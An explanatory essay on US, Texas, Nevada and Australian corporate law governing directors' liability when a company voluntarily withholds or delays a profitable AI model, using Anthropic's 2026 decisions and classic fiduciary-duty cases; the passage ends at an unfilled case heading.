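# Directors' duties and legal exposure when a company voluntarily halts a profitable AI product

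## What halting an AI product means, and who can sue over it

A halt is a company's own decision to withdraw, withhold or delay an AI model for safety reasons. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Its developer charges for access, through monthly subscriptions or by the volume of text the model takes in and produces, and loses that income when access stops. Stockholders, customers who built products on the model and suppliers who rented out the computers to run it may all lose money, and each would sue on different legal grounds.

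The timing of a halt affects how strong claimants' cases are. Withdrawal takes a working product away from paying customers, who have contracts, and anyone who sues over the lost revenue can cite the company's recent accounts. Withholding keeps a finished model off the market, so customers lose nothing they already had, and the revenue the company gives up is only a forecast. The loss from delaying training is more remote still, because the model does not yet exist and nobody knows its abilities or price. During the delay, the company continues to pay its engineers and rent.

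An ordered halt is one that a government or court imposes on the company. Directors who obey a lawful order have not chosen to give up revenue, so stockholders have much less to complain about. Many contracts also excuse a party from performing when the law forbids it. It can be hard to tell whether a halt is voluntary or ordered, as events in 2026 showed.

### Anthropic's two halts in 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, withheld a finished model in spring 2026 and delayed training another that autumn.

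The first decision concerned Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's abilities and risks dated 7 April, announced that the company would not make the model generally available. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and testing had shown that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

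Anthropic withheld the model only partially, offering it for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's *Project Glasswing* page named launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations. Participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), after up to $100 million in free usage credits. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at the time at an annual rate of $30 billion.

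Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Elsewhere in the card, it judged the catastrophic risks covered by the policy to be low. The company therefore gave up the revenue by choice, and its directors could not have told a court that a prior commitment left them no alternative. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, a revision that February had already removed the policy's promise to pause.

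Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, opens with a founders' letter on the episode. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), a commentary on the filing, quotes its statement that the choice meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." The phrase contains no figure, and it comes from a document written to attract investors, partly by presenting the company's restraint as a strength. A reliable figure would be hard to produce because nobody can observe how many customers would have bought the model, or how many of them bought an older Claude model instead.

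Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the second decision in an essay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which says that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it could run longer if the company was dissatisfied with its progress in January.

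*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists further voluntary steps, including paused model launches and a trial rule that the company must wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable successors.

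Outsiders cannot easily check what such a delay costs, or whether it costs anything. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would now use the same weeks and computers for the later stages, as it might have done anyway. That suspicion may be wrong, but a stockholder seeking damages for the delay would face the same difficulty, because they would have to prove what the company would have earned without it.

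### The June 2026 order

Between those two decisions, the US government stopped two Anthropic models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first generally available model in the Mythos class, on 9 June and received an export-control directive three days later. Export controls require a company to get a licence before supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, and they can apply even to foreigners inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model to get past its safeguards, but disputed that the one it had seen was serious.

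CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless cut off every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The legal position therefore differs between customers. The order itself ended the service for a user in Paris, but for an American business the immediate cause was Anthropic's judgment about how to comply. A customer with a contract could argue that the directive did not forbid the company to keep serving US citizens. Anthropic would answer that it could not serve them without also serving people it was forbidden to serve. That answer looks strong for the first days, but it would weaken with each month in which a company could have built a nationality check and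 had not.

The stop was too short to test the point. On 26 June the government allowed some "trusted" US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Access returned on 1 July. Reuters saw the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, and Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change publicly. Lutnick wrote in the letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releasing future models, so a later delay might be partly the company's decision and partly the government's.

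In the same weeks, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, The Jerusalem Post also reports. Because a company is free to refuse a request, at least on paper, directors who agree to one are still exercising judgment, and the law on voluntary decisions still applies to them.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* draws the boundary differently, reserving the term "governed pause" for a stop that is aimed at the next model, takes effect before release and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. That is a sensible test of whether a safety policy has any force, but liability depends on who made the decision and whether they could have made a different one.

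### Directors, officers and stockholders

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners. It signs the contracts, earns the revenue and owes the debts. Stockholders own shares in it and, in most companies, elect the directors (at Anthropic, a trust elects the majority). The directors form a board, which has final authority over the business. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, who run the company from day to day. A halt may therefore be a board resolution or an officer's decision that the board only hears about, and the difference can affect who is liable.

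Directors and officers owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation to act in their interests and not for themselves. One part of it, the duty of care, requires them to inform themselves adequately before they decide. A board that pulled its main product after a ten-minute call, without anyone having read the test results, would risk a claim for breach of this duty, though a Delaware plaintiff has to show gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. The other part, the duty of loyalty, requires good faith and the absence of a conflicting personal interest. A director who voted for a halt while secretly holding a large stake in a rival developer would breach it, even if the vote was carefully researched.

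Where neither problem exists, courts generally apply the business judgment rule and decline to second-guess the decision.

Delaware supplies these rules for many American companies because US courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a corporation, its managers and its stockholders, wherever the company has its offices. Anthropic, for example, has its headquarters in California, but the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, describes it as a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' money against the interests of affected people and a stated public benefit. Delaware also has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges sit without juries and explain their rulings in long written opinions. As Gadinis notes, that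 court distinguished in July 2026 between directors of ordinary corporations, who must focus on stockholder wealth, and directors of public benefit corporations, who must balance these interests. Halting the same product can therefore raise different questions at the two kinds of company.

Delaware law doesn't cover every legal question that a halt raises. Federal statutes govern what a listed company tells investors and whether rivals may agree to slow down, and a commercial contract normally names the law that applies to it.

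### Whose loss it is, and who pays

If a careless halt costs the company $500 million, the claim for that loss belongs to the corporation, even though its stockholders may feel poorer. A stockholder can pursue the claim on the corporation's behalf through a derivative suit, usually against its own directors or officers. Any damages go to the corporation, so the stockholder benefits only through the shares they own. Before suing, the stockholder must ask the board to bring the claim, or give specific reasons why the board could not consider the request fairly.

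In a direct suit, stockholders sue over harm to themselves, such as a misleading statement that led them to overpay for shares, and they keep any money they recover. To distinguish direct from derivative suits, the Delaware Supreme Court asked in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004) who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. A claim for revenue lost in a halt is derivative because the company lost the revenue and would receive any recovery.

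Individual directors seldom pay from their own pockets. Many Delaware companies have an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2022 these clauses may also cover senior officers, but only in direct suits, not derivative ones, so a chief executive who halts a model alone is more exposed to a derivative claim than a board that votes to halt it. The corporation may reimburse legal expenses in a derivative suit. It generally may not reimburse the judgment, because that money is owed to the corporation itself, and liability insurance exists largely to cover such judgments.

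| Who sues | On what ground | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholder, in a derivative suit | The halt was grossly careless, or served a decision-maker's private interest | Directors or officers, or their insurers, to the corporation; an exculpation clause blocks damages from directors for carelessness |
| Stockholder of a public benefit corporation | The board failed to balance the three interests the statute names | Usually nobody in damages; a court may order the board to act or declare its decision unlawful |
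| Stockholder, in an oversight claim | The board in bad faith ignored a serious danger and did *not* halt | Directors or officers, or their insurers, to the corporation |
| People who bought or sold shares | The company misled the market about the model or the halt | The company, executives responsible for the statements, and insurers |
| Customers | The company stopped a service it had promised | The company, often up to a limit in the contract |
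| Computing suppliers | The company stopped paying for capacity it had reserved | The company |
| Investors with negotiated rights | The halt broke a promise in an investment agreement | The company |
| Government agencies | The halt broke a statute, an order or a public contract | The company, through penalties or lost business |
| Antitrust enforcers, customers or rivals | Competitors agreed to halt together | The companies that agreed; private plaintiffs in US courts can recover three times their loss |

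### An invented company

To gauge the size of these claims, suppose a listed Delaware corporation is worth $100 billion. Its model brings in $300 million of revenue a month, 40% of which goes on costs that end when the model goes offline, such as payment processing and electricity. Under a take-or-pay contract, the company must also pay for $100 million of computing a month whether or not it uses it. The board learns of a possible danger and withdraws the model for 90 days.

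| Each month | Model on sale | Model halted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300 million | $0 |
| Costs that a halt avoids | $120 million | $0 |
| Take-or-pay computing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Remainder | $80 million | −$100 million |

Salaries and other fixed costs are the same in both columns, so they don't affect the difference. The halt leaves the company $180 million a month worse off, or $540 million over the 90 days, which is 0.54% of its market value. A plaintiff's lawyer might cite the $900 million in lost revenue instead, but that figure doesn't subtract the $360 million in costs the company avoids. Adding the $300 million computing bill to the $540 million would also be a mistake, because the company owed that bill with or without the halt.

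The bill still matters because the company must pay $300 million in a quarter when the model brings in nothing. The true loss is below $540 million if the company can use the idle machines for research or sublet them, and higher if customers move to a competitor and stay there. The hypothetical contract is modest for the industry. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing.

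## How courts review a decision to give up revenue

If a stockholder of the hypothetical company sued its directors in Delaware over the $540 million that the 90-day withdrawal cost, the suit would probably fail before anyone testified. The stockholder must first persuade a judge to take control of the claim away from the board, and then show that the complaint describes something worse than an expensive decision. The court would hear evidence about why the board withdrew the model only if the stockholder succeeded at both steps.

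### Getting the company's records

A derivative plaintiff who hasn't asked the board to sue must state specific facts about the directors in the complaint, whereas most plaintiffs can fill in the details later from documents the other side must hand over. To find such facts, a stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, may inspect certain company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. In a 2003 opinion in the Disney litigation, the Delaware Court of Chancery remarked that judges had repeatedly urged plaintiffs to do this before filing.

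In March 2025, Delaware's Senate Bill 21 narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. The law aimed, among other things, to limit "vexatious" demands, according to *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher. Stockholders can now generally get formal material, such as board minutes and the papers directors received before a vote, but not emails. But if a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent, so a board that decides in a group chat to halt a product may have to hand over the chat.

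The stockholder would search this material for anything that weakens the board's position:

- no minutes, or minutes that record a vote and no discussion;
- no test results or expert advice;
- a director with money in a competing developer;
- signs that the safety reason covered for some other motive.

### Asking the board to sue

Boards usually refuse a stockholder's request that the company sue, and courts tend to defer to the refusal as a business decision. Most plaintiffs therefore skip the request and argue that it would have been futile.

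The current test of futility comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to the company's shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. By then it had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover that money without first asking the board to sue.

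A court takes the directors one at a time and asks three questions:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half the board, the stockholder may go ahead. The test applies to the board in office when the suit begins, which may not be the board that made the decision.

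Facebook had nine directors, so the fund had to show that five could not be impartial. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three, but the fund failed to discredit two more. It challenged Reed Hastings, whose company Netflix bought advertising from Facebook, but did not show in its complaint that the purchases mattered much to Netflix. It also challenged Peter Thiel, an early investor whom it described as Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor. The court held that ordinary friendship and business dealings do not show that a director is beholden to someone. That holding would help an AI company, since people in the industry often invest in, buy from and socialise with one another.

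The fund also argued that the board had approved the plan carelessly, but this failed because of Facebook's exculpation clause. Directors who cannot owe damages for carelessness do not face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, so they can still judge impartially whether the company should sue. If the invented company has such a clause, a stockholder who alleges only that the directors never read the test results would lose at this stage, even if the allegation is true. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that consequence, reasoning that an independent board may reasonably decide that even a claim likely to succeed is not worth the time and money.

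### The business judgment rule

The directors can also ask the court to dismiss the complaint because the facts it alleges, even if true, would not entitle the plaintiff to anything. Under *In re Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), a plaintiff who wants only money must allege, against each director, disloyalty, bad faith or some other wrong that the exculpation clause does not cover.

The business judgment rule underlies both stages. Under the rule, courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. If the plaintiff cannot rebut that presumption, the court asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose, not whether it was wise or what it cost. If the plaintiff does rebut it, the directors may have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company, which in most cases means a fair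 process and a fair price. A halt has no price because the company makes no deal with anyone, so a court would presumably look at who pushed for the halt, what they stood to gain, and whether an impartial board would have stopped the product for as long.

*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, which an Illinois appeals court decided in 1968, is probably the classic case closest to a voluntary product halt. The Chicago Cubs, a baseball team owned by a Delaware corporation, refused to play at night. The plaintiff, whom the Illinois Courts website describes as a 27-year-old lawyer with two shares, pointed out that the other 19 major-league teams played night games, while the Cubs had lost money on baseball every year from 1961 to 1965. He blamed Philip Wrigley, the team's president and owner of about 80% of the stock, who thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the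 neighbourhood. According to the complaint, Wrigley had admitted that he did not care whether lights would make the company money.

The court dismissed the suit anyway. It supplied two business reasons of its own, that a decline in the neighbourhood might keep fans away and that it might reduce the value of the ballpark. It also held that directors need not copy their competitors, which would help a developer whose rivals keep selling similar models. Finally, it found that the plaintiff had not alleged that night games would leave the company better off, because he had counted the cost of installing lights but not the cost of operating them or of playing at night. A stockholder who sued the invented company for its full $900 million in lost revenue would similarly be ignoring the costs of earning that revenue.

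*Shlensky* can be read in more than one way, because the judges found that a policy might benefit the company even though its main owner had allegedly justified it on other grounds. The case does not settle whether directors may openly put safety ahead of profit.

In *Kamin v. American Express Company* (Greenfield, 1976), a New York court dismissed a suit over a decision whose cost was much easier to measure. American Express had paid $29.9 million for shares in the brokerage firm Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, but the shares were now worth about $4 million. If the company had sold them, it could have used the loss to save about $8 million in tax. The board chose to distribute the shares to stockholders instead, which gave up the tax saving.

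It reasoned that a sale would cut reported profits by $25 million and so hurt the share price. This was not a strong argument, because the brokerage's shares traded publicly and any analyst could work out the loss. But the directors had held a special meeting to consider the plaintiffs' objection, and the minutes showed that they knew about the tax saving. Greenfield held that a court should not choose between the two courses of action. A board that halts a profitable AI product would want the same kind of record, stating both the expected loss and the reason for accepting it.

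### How a plaintiff can rebut the presumption

The book chapter *Why Didn't the Cubs Have to Play Night Baseball?* notes that courts have held directors liable in very few cases for failing to maximise stockholders' wealth. It lists five grounds for overcoming the business judgment rule: fraud, illegality, self-dealing, an uninformed decision and waste of the company's assets.

**Gross negligence.** The leading example of an uninformed decision is the Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. He presented the deal to the board in a 20-minute talk on 20 September 1980. Most of the directors had not known what the meeting was for. The board had no documents and no valuation of the company, and it approved the sale after about two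 hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent, even though the stockholders were getting far more than the market price. It judged the directors on what they knew when they made the decision, and considered separately whether anything they did later had corrected it. The court also stressed that there had been no emergency.

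Directors who withdraw a model within hours because testers have just shown that it can help someone build a weapon have a good reason for acting on incomplete information. That reason no longer holds if the model stays offline for 90 days, because they then have plenty of time to commission tests and meet again. It also does not apply to a board that delays training by six weeks when nothing has gone wrong.

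**Bad faith.** In *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that gross negligence alone can never amount to bad faith. Disney had hired Michael Ovitz as its president and dismissed him after 14 months, at a cost of about $130 million in severance. The directors won at trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed. It treated an actual intent to do harm as bad faith, and approved the trial judge's definition of another kind, the "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities".

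A board that halted a model without reading anything about it would probably be grossly negligent. To prove bad faith, a plaintiff would need evidence that the directors knew they should investigate and deliberately did not, or that they meant the halt to serve something other than the company. A false reason for the halt can be evidence of bad faith. For example, a board might cite safety when its real aim is to hide the model's commercial failure or to punish a customer who criticised the chief executive. Messages showing that nobody had mentioned safety until the press release would then be very damaging. Directors may still have several motives, and a genuine safety concern is not a pretext just because the halt also saves money on computing.

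If directors halt a product to make the company less attractive to a hostile bidder, Delaware judges would treat the halt as a takeover defence and examine it more closely than an ordinary decision. They would ask whether the directors had reasonable grounds to see a threat and whether their response was proportionate to it.

**Conflict of interest.** A director who owns part of a rival may gain when customers leave. Suppose a director of the invented company holds $10 million of its stock and $200 million of a competitor's. The director would lose $54,000 if the company's value fell by 0.54%, but would gain $2 million if the competitor's shares rose by 1%. No stockholder could be confident that this director's vote was based on the safety evidence.

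The 2025 amendments made part of this area more predictable. Section 144 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* now defines a material interest as a benefit that stockholders generally do not share and that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity, and it sets out safe harbors for conflicted dealings. In the simplest, the conflicted director discloses the interest, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the decision in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve it. The decision is also protected if disinterested stockholders approve it or if it is proved fair.

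These provisions do not fit a halt neatly. The safe harbor for directors concerns the company's dealings with its directors or with another business in which they have an interest. A company that stops selling its own model is not obviously dealing with anyone. The safe harbor for controlling stockholders is broader. It covers any act that gives them a benefit other stockholders do not get, so it could cover a halt that helped a controlling stockholder's other AI company. A board with a conflicted director would be wise to follow the approval procedure anyway, because a vote by informed and impartial colleagues is good evidence even where the statute does not apply.

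The amendments also give directors of listed companies a presumption of disinterest if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome it. Because those rules mainly concern a director's ties to the company itself, someone with a large stake in a rival could pass. A plaintiff would then have to find the stake by inspecting records or from public filings. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to parts of Senate Bill 21 under the state's constitution in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on 27 February 2026, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. The court also upheld the retroactive application of those parts, according to Simpson Thacher.

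A company wastes its assets when it gives them up for so little that no reasonable businessperson could think the exchange worthwhile. Plaintiffs rarely prove this. The Disney stockholders argued that $130 million for 14 months' work was waste, and lost. A board that halts an AI product gives up revenue for a lower risk of accidents, lawsuits and lasting damage to the company's reputation. Even a small reduction in risk is worth something, so a waste claim would succeed only in an extreme case, such as the permanent destruction of a profitable model that nobody had any reason to think dangerous.

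### What a win would be worth, and who would pay

A stockholder who met these requirements would still have to prove the company's loss. The directors would reply that the halt also spared the company possible liabilities. If the model had a 3% chance of causing a disaster for which the company would owe $20 billion, the halt avoided an expected cost of $600 million, which is more than the $540 million the company lost. Each side would hire experts to argue about the 3% estimate, with no way to observe whether the disaster would have happened.

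Directors seldom pay damages for carelessness. *Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware courts have held disinterested directors liable for it, according to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, an online law textbook. The case settled for about $23.5 million. In *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001), Robert Pritzker, whose family had bought the directors' company, Trans Union, recalled that insurance paid about $10 million, leaving each director to pay about $1.35 million. He said one director had been in hospital throughout the sale and another had died, leaving his widow responsible for his share. The Pritzkers thought the directors had done nothing wrong and paid 90% of each share, on condition that the directors gave the other 10% to charity.

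Insurance premiums for directors rose sharply after the ruling, and in 1986 Delaware added section 102(b)(7) to its corporation statute, which allows exculpation clauses. These clauses are now standard, but they don't cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. They also block only damages, so a judge could still order a grossly negligent board to reconsider a halt. A stockholder seeking such an order would have to move quickly, because a 90-day halt could be over before the court ruled. In *Kamin*, the plaintiffs never asked for a temporary order, and American Express distributed the shares while the case was pending.

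Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. They must reasonably believe that an expert is competent in the subject, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care. An internal safety team's report can qualify. The Delaware Supreme Court refused this protection in *Van Gorkom* because the chief executive had described a contract he had never read, and nobody had asked him about it. At Disney, two members of the pay committee relied on colleagues who had worked through the figures with a pay consultant. The committee met for only an hour and saw a summary of the contract's terms rather than a draft, but the Delaware Supreme Court found that sufficient. By that standard, directors considering a halt need not read every test log, but someone who has read them should explain the results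 and answer questions.

Legal fees are a more realistic worry for most directors than damages. Under section 145 of the Delaware Code, the company may pay a director's fees during the case if the director promises to repay any money they turn out not to be entitled to. A director who wins has a right to reimbursement. Insurance has to cover any settlement or judgment in a derivative suit. The company may buy this insurance from an insurer it owns, but that insurer cannot pay for fraud or illegal personal profit that a court has finally established. A $540 million judgment could easily exceed the policy's limit, and the directors would then owe the rest.

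Directors who act in bad faith lose most of this protection. As the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson (2006) pointed out during the Disney litigation, they lose exculpation and indemnification, and perhaps their insurance.

### When the chief executive acts alone

A chief executive who learns that people are using a model to attack a power grid might halt it before the board can meet. Acting alone is legally riskier than a board vote because, as the National Law Review notes, exculpation clauses do not protect officers against derivative claims. Also being a director adds little protection, because the clause for directors covers only what they do as directors. Section 141(e) does not help either, because it protects only directors who rely on reports.

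Other employees may have no exculpation at all. According to the law firm Mintz (2022), the clause can protect only officers whom Delaware law treats as having agreed to be sued there. These are mostly top executives, so a head of safety with the power to switch a model off might not be protected. Mintz adds that outside advisers can be liable for helping an officer breach the duty of care, even when a clause protects the officer.

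The requirement to ask the board partly makes up for this. If the chief executive acted alone, the other directors face no liability for the halt, so they can usually decide impartially whether the company should sue. In practice the chief executive is safe as long as the board is content. That can change if the board dismisses the chief executive, a buyer takes over the company, or a bankruptcy trustee acquires its claims. The board, buyer or trustee could then bring the company's claim for carelessness, and the exculpation clause would not stop them.

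A board can reduce this exposure with little effort by passing a resolution in advance that lets named officers stop a model in an emergency, and then meeting within a few days of a halt to decide whether it should continue. The invented company loses $180 million a month, or about $6 million a day. If the board takes over the decision on the fourth day, the chief executive answers for about $18 million of the loss. The remaining $522 million results from a decision by directors whom the exculpation clause fully covers.

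### Texas, Nevada and Australia

Delaware's judges developed the business judgment rule case by case. Some other jurisdictions have written it into statute.

| Law | Who is protected | What a plaintiff must prove to obtain damages |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, with an exculpation clause | Directors; senior officers in direct suits only | Disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit |
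| Texas | Directors and officers of listed companies, and of others that opt in | A breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |
| Nevada | Directors and officers, unless the company's articles say otherwise | A breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law |
| Australia | Directors and other officers | Carelessness, if the defendant cannot meet the statute's four conditions |

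The difference matters most to a chief executive who halts a model alone. In Texas and Nevada, that executive would not be liable for damages even for gross negligence, including in a derivative suit. Texas adopted its rule in May 2025, and the same law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for stockholders who want to bring a derivative suit. At the invented company, a 3% stake would be worth $3 billion, so a minimum that high would exclude almost everyone except large funds and founders.

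Australia's rule, in section 180(2) of the Corporations Act 2001, protects directors less. The decision-makers must have acted in good faith and for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest in the matter, informed themselves as far as they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. A belief counts as rational unless no reasonable person in their position would hold it. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), a New South Wales judge held that defendants must prove these conditions, whereas in Delaware the plaintiff must rebut a presumption. Australia's companies regulator can also sue directors for careless decisions and ask a court to fine them or ban them from managing companies. An Australian board that halted a model would therefore need good records even if every stockholder supported the halt.

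## Whether an ordinary company may put safety before profit

The business judgment rule protects directors who believe that a decision serves the company. But a board may halt an AI model because the model could hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Delaware's statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh that harm, but it does not require this of directors of an ordinary corporation. Four cases are the best guide to how far directors of an ordinary corporation may go in acting on it.

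### Dodge v. Ford Motor Company (1919)

The Ford Motor Company had $2 million of capital and earned far more than it needed. It paid regular dividends of $1.2 million a year, paid another $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915, and still held a surplus of about $112 million, according to *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy* (Rhee, 2023). In 1916 Henry Ford, who controlled the company, decided to stop the special dividends indefinitely. He wanted to build a huge factory and cut the price of his cars. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a minority of the shares, sued.

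Ford testified that he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. Kawaguchi recounts that when the Dodges' lawyer asked whether the law mentioned "doing people good" by making cars, Ford replied that he didn't know much about law. The trial judge ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million and blocked the factory.

Michigan's Supreme Court upheld the order that Ford pay a dividend but let the company build its factory, remarking that its judges were not business experts. The judges wrote that a corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it (opinion reprinted in Open Textbooks' *Payment of Dividends*, 2016). A company could build a hospital for its workers, for example, but could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at its stockholders' expense.

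Halting a product is more like the factory expansion in Dodge v. Ford than the withheld dividend. Both the halt and the expansion are decisions about how to run the business, and the court let the expansion proceed even though Ford had given charitable reasons for it. A board would face more legal risk if it permanently stopped selling a model because the company had made enough money.

Ford probably had a business case. He needed cash for construction, and high pay helped keep unions out of his plants. But saying so in court might have damaged his standing with workers and car buyers. Bainbridge (2023), a law professor who defends the ruling, examines that business case and notes that Ford declined to make it. An AI company may also be tempted to leave out its commercial reasons, because a press release about sacrificing profit for humanity is good publicity, but the release would be poor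 evidence if the decision were challenged in court.

### eBay v. Newmark (2010)

The Delaware case that plaintiffs would cite most often is *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010). It concerns craigslist, a classified advertising website that charged for very few of its ads. eBay owned 28.4% of the company, and Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and dominated the board. In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site.

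Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures. One staggered the directors' terms so that eBay could no longer elect a director alone. Another issued new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%. The Delaware Court of Chancery calculated that eBay would have needed 25% to elect a director under the old voting system. The third, a "poison pill", would heavily dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. The two men defended the pill as a way to preserve craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths.

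Chandler cancelled the poison pill and the share issue. He upheld the staggered terms because keeping a competitor away from confidential information was a legitimate business purpose, as Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* explains. In his view, a company may protect a culture that makes it money, but the two men had not proved that craigslist's culture did. They had chosen a for-profit corporation, he wrote, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) quotes this passage and notes that many commentators took it to settle that a for-profit corporation may pursue only stockholders' wealth.

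The result was narrower than that. Chandler reviewed the poison pill under the stricter test for takeover defences. He did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, although free listings cost it far more revenue than the pill could. A halt usually takes no votes or shares from anyone, so a court would start from the ordinary presumption in the directors' favour. The case would pose more risk to founders who used a halt to force out an unwelcome investor.

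### Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company (2023)

Under that ordinary presumption, a moral stand can be only loosely connected to stockholders' money. In early 2022 Florida's legislature was passing a bill to limit what teachers could say in class about sexual orientation and gender identity. Disney, one of the state's largest employers, took no public position, and its employees and creative partners protested. The board held a special meeting on 8 March, and the next day the chief executive, Bob Chapek, told stockholders that the company opposed the bill. Florida's politicians then voted to dissolve the special district through which Disney governed the 25,000 acres around its theme parks, but they later kept the district and appointed its supervisors themselves.

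Kenneth Simeone, a Disney stockholder since 1973, demanded company records to find out whether the directors had put their politics ahead of the company. He needed only a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. Will (2023), in *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, held that he had shown only that he disagreed with the board. The directors had weighed a political backlash against damage to morale, and could conclude that answering employees' concerns was "rationally related" to long-term value. Will also found that the demand really served the purposes of Simeone's lawyers and that Disney had already given him the documents he needed, either of which would have been enough to defeat the demand.

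An AI developer can make a similar argument. It competes for a small number of researchers, some of whom might leave if it sold a model they thought dangerous. That gives the board a business reason for a halt that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how likely an accident is. The board would need some evidence of this, though. Disney's employees had complained loudly and in public, but an AI developer's directors would be guessing if they had never asked their researchers.

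### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024)

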